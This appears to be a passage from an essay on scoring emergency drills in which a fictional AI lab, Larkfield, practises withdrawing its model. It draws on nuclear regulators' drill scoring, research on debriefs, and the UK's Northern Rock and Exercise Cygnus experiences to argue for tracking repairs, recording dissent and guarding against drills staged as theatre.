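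Conflicting government orders are the hardest part to rehearse, because each government may be acting lawfully. The Credit Suisse plan had a milder version of this problem. Swiss law allowed FINMA to turn the bank's debt into shares, but US law treated the exchange as a sale of securities, which needed registration or an exemption. American regulators could not confirm an exemption in advance, so the bank had to rely on its own lawyers' opinion.

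In Larkfield's drill, a US official orders the company at 2 pm to cut off every user outside the United States and keep the reason secret. At 2:30 pm, an EU official demands a full explanation by the next morning. Larkfield can withdraw Lark everywhere, but that would not resolve the conflict over secrecy. Its lawyers might ask the US official to approve a summary for the EU, or ask the two officials to speak to each other. The organiser should make sure the officials have not spoken before the drill, and see how long Larkfield takes to put them in touch.

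In another round, one government orders Larkfield to withdraw Lark while another orders it to keep Lark running for hospitals. If each order covers only the territory of the government that issued it, Larkfield may be able to obey both by turning Lark off in the first region and leaving it on in the second. The engineers need to know beforehand whether they can separate the regions within a few hours, and whether any hospital in the second region sends its requests through servers in the first.

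## Scoring a drill and acting on what it finds

After its drills, Larkfield will have a long record of calls, times and arguments, and somebody has to judge whether the company did well. US nuclear plants have scored their emergency drills under a common national system since 2000, and a lab can borrow much of the method. But the lab still has to fix the problems its drills find. British authorities twice ran exercises that exposed serious weaknesses in their emergency plans, first for failing banks and later for a flu pandemic, and had not fixed them when a real emergency came. A lab should probably judge its drills mainly by how many of the problems they uncover are fixed by the next one.

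### How nuclear plants score drills

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks whether a plant's staff promptly and correctly carry out three required tasks: classifying the emergency at one of four official levels of severity, notifying the state or local authorities, and, if radiation could endanger the public, recommending protective action such as evacuation.

Each occasion that calls for one of these steps is an "opportunity". A scenario that reaches the highest level, a general emergency, creates four opportunities: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, working out a recommendation, and passing it on. Staff have 15 minutes to classify the emergency once their instruments show that the plant has crossed a threshold, and another 15 to contact the first authority. They also have 15 minutes to work out a recommendation once the data are available, and another 15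 to pass it on.

The plant's score is the share of opportunities in the previous eight quarters that staff handled accurately and on time. Real emergencies count as well as drills. In an example from the NRC guideline, a plant succeeds in 75 of 84 opportunities and scores 89.3%.

That plant would fall just short. Under the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), in force since January 2025, a score below 90% moves a plant from the green band to white, and a score below 70% moves it to yellow. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a plant in the white band must find the cause, undergo an extra inspection and discuss its repairs with NRC managers. A plant in the yellow band must also examine whether its safety culture contributed, and its meeting with the managers is normally public. If a single miss leaves the score above 90%, the plant is responsible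 for correcting the problem on its own.

Several rules make the score harder to manipulate:

- The plant must say beforehand which drills will count, and can't drop one because it went badly.
- If a controller coaches a player towards the right answer, the opportunity counts as a failure.
- Declaring an emergency that the evidence doesn't justify is also a failure.
- Staff may not use the 15 minutes to try to fix the plant and avoid declaring an emergency.

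These details come from the guideline's seventh revision. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, the eighth revision replaced it in January 2025. The formula and thresholds are the same, and prompting is still a possible reason to fail an opportunity under the July 2026 inspection procedure.

The 90% threshold has a weak statistical basis. NRC staff reviewed inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 and estimated that plants had failed 51 of 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. They assumed success wherever inspectors hadn't recorded a problem. To allow for normal variation, they subtracted the square root of the success rate, which they put at 9.7 points, and rounded the result up to 90%. The NRC concedes that this may not be a rigorous use of the standard deviation.

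The 90% threshold works reasonably well. The NRC expected a plant to have about 120 opportunities in two years. If the true success rate is 96% and failures are independent, the standard deviation is only about 1.8 percentage points, so a good plant would hardly ever fall below 90% through bad luck. But failures tend to cluster, so one disastrous drill could still pull it below the threshold.

A plant could also earn a high score by drilling one excellent team. The NRC worried that plants would coach the same people through "dress rehearsals" before scoring them, so it added a second measure, which requires at least 80% of the people in key emergency roles to have taken part in a drill or real event in the past two years. A lab needs a similar rule for deputies and night-shift engineers.

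It is less clear that a high score means a plant is ready for an accident. When the NRC tried the measure on data from 70 plants, the low scorers were generally those whose emergency preparedness already seemed to be declining. This shows that the score agrees with inspectors' judgement, but the inspectors had watched many of the same exercises. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reported that every indicator outside the green band from 2015 to 2024 concerned sudden changes in a reactor's operation, which implies that no plant's drill score fell below 90% in those ten years. Plants may have become very good at these tasks, or they may have learned to pass this test.

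The NRC has since reduced its own checks. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC will inspect how plants evaluate their drills every two years instead of every year. The NRC expects its wider changes to cut routine inspection hours by about 38%. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will also phase out, by 2028, the mock attacks it runs to test plants' security guards. Plants will then run these tests themselves, and the NRC will only observe. It is too early to say whether plants will mark themselves more generously.

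### Does reviewing a drill improve performance?

Researchers have tested after-action reviews, the structured discussions that follow a drill, more thoroughly than drills themselves. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. Those who held reviews outperformed those who didn't by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations across several measures of training.

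If performance follows a bell curve, the first estimate means that an average team with reviews does better than about 75% of teams without them. The second estimate raises this to about 79%. The 25% improvement often quoted from the first result seems to describe the move from the 50th to the 75th percentile. It doesn't mean that teams make a quarter fewer mistakes.

Keiser and Arthur found that reviews worked better when people could consult an objective record of events, such as a video. A lab should therefore record calls and save chat messages during a drill, because executives who argued for an hour may remember deciding in ten minutes.

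These are large effects for any kind of training, but many of the studies involved small teams that soon repeated a similar task. The task was often simulated, though Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found similar benefits in real and simulated settings. A lab's executives get far less practice at withdrawing models than a surgical team gets at its work. They may face one real halt in several years, with different facts and new colleagues, and may never learn whether they were right.

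Reviews will probably help most with tasks that recur in every drill, such as phoning people, saving logs and moving traffic to the fallback model, but there is much less reason to expect similar improvement in the executives' judgement. Skills also fade. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, so staff should rehearse the basic tasks more often than once a year.

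Research on full emergency exercises is weaker. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of disaster training for hospital staff. Drills seemed to familiarise people with procedures and expose problems in communication and command, but the studies had too many flaws to support firm conclusions. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed exercises for health emergencies and found that the benefits were mostly that participants gained knowledge and confidence and that the exercises revealed gaps. Few studies can compare how organisations with and without exercises handled the same real disaster. Gains in confidence are also weak evidence that an exercise worked, since people can become more confident without improving their skills.

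*Reviewing the Team's Performance*, from the US health research agency AHRQ, gives simple advice for the discussion. The leader reviews the main events, asks what went well and what the team could improve, avoids blaming individuals, and ends by setting goals. At a lab, junior staff should probably speak first, because few engineers will contradict a chief executive who has just called the drill a success.

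### Weaknesses that nobody fixed

Before the financial crisis, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority shared responsibility for dealing with failing British banks, and they held joint exercises to prepare. By 2004 they knew their arrangements had gaps. Britain had no special legal procedure for failing banks, so the authorities would have had to use ordinary insolvency, which could have frozen customers' accounts. Deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full, plus 90% of the next £33,000.

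On 13 September 2007 news broke that Northern Rock, a large mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued outside its branches the next morning. Anyone with more than £2,000 in an account had good reason to join them. The run eased only after the chancellor promised on 17 September to guarantee deposits. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

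The National Audit Office and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee examined the case in 2009. The committee concluded that the Treasury had known about the shortcomings since 2004 but hadn't made fixing them a priority. The delay is understandable, because changing the law is slow and a British bank run seemed very unlikely, but most emergencies worth rehearsing seem unlikely beforehand. Parliament created a permanent procedure in 2009, and the authorities used it to sell Silicon Valley Bank UK in 2023.

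Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's plans for a severe flu pandemic over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, including ministers, health officials and local emergency planners. The official report concluded that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons.

By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had fully dealt with only eight of them, according to the National Audit Office. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work, and the board in charge of pandemic flu readiness did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The government published the Cygnus report in October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it.

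The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised this record in its first report, in July 2024, and found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Cygnus began after the imaginary flu had spread widely, so participants did not practise containing it through mass testing or contact tracing. Completing all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap. Similarly, a lab that rehearses only jailbreaks could fix every problem it finds and still be unready for the theft of a model's weights.

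In both cases, officials knew about the weakness but put more urgent work ahead of fixing it. The same could easily happen at a lab, where the engineers who need to repair the withdrawal procedure may also be preparing the next launch.

### A scorecard for a lab

Larkfield holds a functional exercise with a new scenario, in which engineers withdraw Lark from a test copy of its systems. A warning arrives at 2:00 pm. The table shows how Larkfield could score the exercise. The targets are rough, and Larkfield should adjust them after each drill.

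| Measure | How to count it | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a decision-maker | From the warning until someone who may withdraw the model is on the line | 30 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Time to decide | From when testers first reproduce the problem until someone records a decision | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Time to switch off | From the order until test requests fail everywhere | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |
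| Critical customers reached | Share of the priority list that confirms the warning within an hour of the order | 100% | 194 of 200, or 97% |
| Contradictory statements | Messages to staff, customers or the press that conflict with the public notice | 0 | 2 |
| Dissent heard | Share of those who privately disagreed who said so before the decision | 100% | 1 of 4 |

The testers reproduced the problem at 2:30 pm, eight minutes after the safety officer joined the call. The safety officer ordered the withdrawal at 3:45 pm, and the last copy stopped responding at 4:20 pm. The players spent more than half of the 140 minutes after the warning deciding. If Larkfield wants to withdraw a model much faster, it should look first at what the executives were waiting for.

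To measure dissent, the organiser had each player write down a preferred decision before the final discussion. Four players thought Larkfield should restrict Lark instead of withdrawing it, but only one told the others. The organiser can also ask the safety officer afterwards to explain the strongest objection. If the officer can't, they may have let people speak without listening to them.

Larkfield met only one of its six targets, but the board would learn very little from a combined score of 17%. That score would give a five-minute delay the same weight as six critical customers, three of them ambulance services, never confirming the warning. The board needs to see all six results, with the names of the customers the company failed to reach.

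One perfect drill wouldn't prove much either. If Larkfield had an 80% chance of meeting each target, and the results were independent, it would still meet all six in about a quarter of its drills. With two drills a year, it would collect 24 results in two years, compared with about 120 at a nuclear plant. *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), from the nuclear trade body NEI, suggests counting missed objectives over eight quarters instead of calculating a pass rate. That method would suit a lab with few drills.

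Outsiders shouldn't use these scores to rank labs, because each lab would choose its own targets and scenarios. The NRC considered scoring plants on the share of drill objectives they met, but rejected the idea because plants set different objectives and judged them differently.

### Scoring a decision not to halt

A team that halts the model whatever the evidence would pass every drill in which the danger is real. Suppose Larkfield runs eight short tabletop scenarios over two years, and the evidence justifies a halt in four of them. A team that always halts gets four right, and so does a team that never halts. The organiser should therefore record how many necessary halts the players ordered and how many unnecessary ones they avoided, and should keep the two counts separate because missing a real danger usually does more harm than an unnecessary halt.

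Scorers should judge the players on what they knew at the time. Nuclear plants sometimes declare an emergency and later retract it, and NRC (2019) proposed new guidance on how to score the original decision in such cases. Under related NRC wording, facts that emerge after the event have "no relevance" to the assessment. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* lists an answer on retracted emergencies as now included in the guideline.

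In a lab's drill, three outside experts could read the evidence that players will have when they decide, without knowing how the scenario ends. Each expert would estimate the chance that a halt would prevent serious harm. The break-even probability in Larkfield's first scenario is 1.2%, so estimates of 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.7% would make leaving Lark online the right decision, even if the organiser had written in the sealed note that the danger was real. If the estimates fell on both sides of 1.2%, the organiser should accept either decision and look at how the players reached it.

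Players who decide not to halt should record their reasons, the new fact that would change their minds, and who will check again and when. Engineers should get ready to switch the model off in case that fact appears. For these players, the scorecard should show "not tested" for the time to switch off rather than a zero, because players could otherwise improve their score by ordering a halt they didn't need.

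Counting real halts as failures would create the opposite problem. The NRC pays closer attention to a plant with more than three unplanned emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, in roughly a year of operation. Some industry representatives warned that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand if doing so counted against them. The NRC tested a replacement measure for six months but kept the original, partly because the new one would probably have missed some scrams.

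In one case presented to the NRC, operators shut down a reactor because they believed equipment was about to fail. The fault turned out to be minor, but the shutdown still counted. A lab's board should know how many halts the company has ordered, but it shouldn't set a target for reducing them.

### Making sure the repairs happen

Each weakness needs an owner, a deadline and a test that will show whether the repair works. The owner should be one person with enough authority and money to finish the job. After the exercise above, Larkfield's list might look like this:

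| Weakness | Owner | Deadline | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's copy of Lark was missing from the list | Head of infrastructure | 2 weeks | A different shift withdraws an old model everywhere |
| Six critical customers did not confirm the warning | Head of customer support | 1 week | A test message at night |
| Two employees contradicted the public notice | Communications director | 1 month | A surprise call from a fictional reporter to other staff |
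| Three people kept their objections to themselves | Chief executive | 3 months | Another comparison of private and spoken views |

Larkfield should count a repair as finished only after it passes the repeat test. Otherwise an owner could meet the deadline by writing a new procedure that nobody has tried. The NRC considered measuring whether plants completed repairs on time, but dropped the idea because plants defined "on time" differently.

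The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) warns inspectors that a single success, for instance by one well-drilled team, doesn't necessarily show that a plant has solved a problem. A single recurrence doesn't prove that the repair failed either, so inspectors look at the whole history. The NRC may also require another exercise if a plant reuses a scenario that the same staff have recently practised. When Larkfield retests a weakness, it should change the scenario.

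Under the same procedure, inspectors also check whether a plant reviews itself honestly. They watch the exercise and write down the weaknesses they see, but don't reveal them until the plant has completed its own review and presented the results to senior managers. They then look for anything the plant missed. Larkfield could ask an outside observer to do this. If the observer lists nine weaknesses and Larkfield's review contains only six of them, the board should ask why the other three are missing.

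The safety committee should receive the scorecard, the observer's list and a list of all overdue repairs within a month. Anyone who misses a deadline should explain the delay to the committee in person. If the committee accepts a weakness, it should record who agreed and for how long. It should also be able to delay the next launch until the company has repaired any fault that could prevent a withdrawal. The Treasury and the health officials had no such deadline to force them to finish their repairs.

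Larkfield can publish some of this without helping attackers. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the British government publish a summary of each exercise's findings within three months and a plan of action within six. The NRC publishes annual assessments of individual plants and announced letters on all 95 operating reactors (NRC, 2026), but withholds details of their security.

A lab could follow the same timetable and publish the date and type of each drill, which senior executives took part, whether an outsider observed it, and how many weaknesses it found. It should also say how many repairs have passed a repeat test and how many are overdue. It can keep the scenario, contact details and unrepaired weaknesses private. Publishing a pass rate would tempt the lab to choose easy scenarios. A large number of weaknesses may only mean the drill was hard, so the number of overdue repairs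 is more informative.

### Are drills just theatre?

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that organisations often write plans for disasters they can't control, mainly to persuade others that they can. He called these plans "fantasy documents". A drill can serve the same purpose. A lab might rehearse an easy jailbreak every year, announce that all went well, and use the result to reassure regulators about a model it would never withdraw. Its executives might come to believe these reassurances themselves.

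Some evidence supports this worry. The nuclear plants' ten years without a failing drill score may mean their test has become too easy. Britain ranked second in the world for pandemic preparedness in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, while most of the lessons from Cygnus had not been fully acted on.

But this objection is a better argument against easy drills than against drills in general. Cygnus did not create false confidence, since its report said plainly that the country wasn't ready. The problem was that officials didn't act on it. Cancelling drills also wouldn't make a lab's leaders more realistic, because they can be just as overconfident about a plan they have never tried.

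A lab can make a drill harder to stage-manage by letting an outsider choose the date and approve the scenario. The NRC (2026) has inspectors check before an exercise that its scenario will give staff a chance to demonstrate the key skills. Outsiders can also look at what the lab did after its drills. If several in a row have never led it to spend money, change a contract or delay a launch, they are probably just for show. These checks won't work if the leaders are determined to learn nothing, since they can hire a friendly observer and approve every delay.

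Larkfield can also measure false confidence directly by having the executives write down, before each drill, the result they expect on every line of the scorecard. If they predict that engineers will switch Lark off in ten minutes and it takes 35, they have learned that their plan depended on a bad estimate. If their predictions get closer to the results over several drills with different scenarios, the drills are making the executives more realistic. If the predictions stay too optimistic, the executives should stop citing the drills as evidence that the company is ready.
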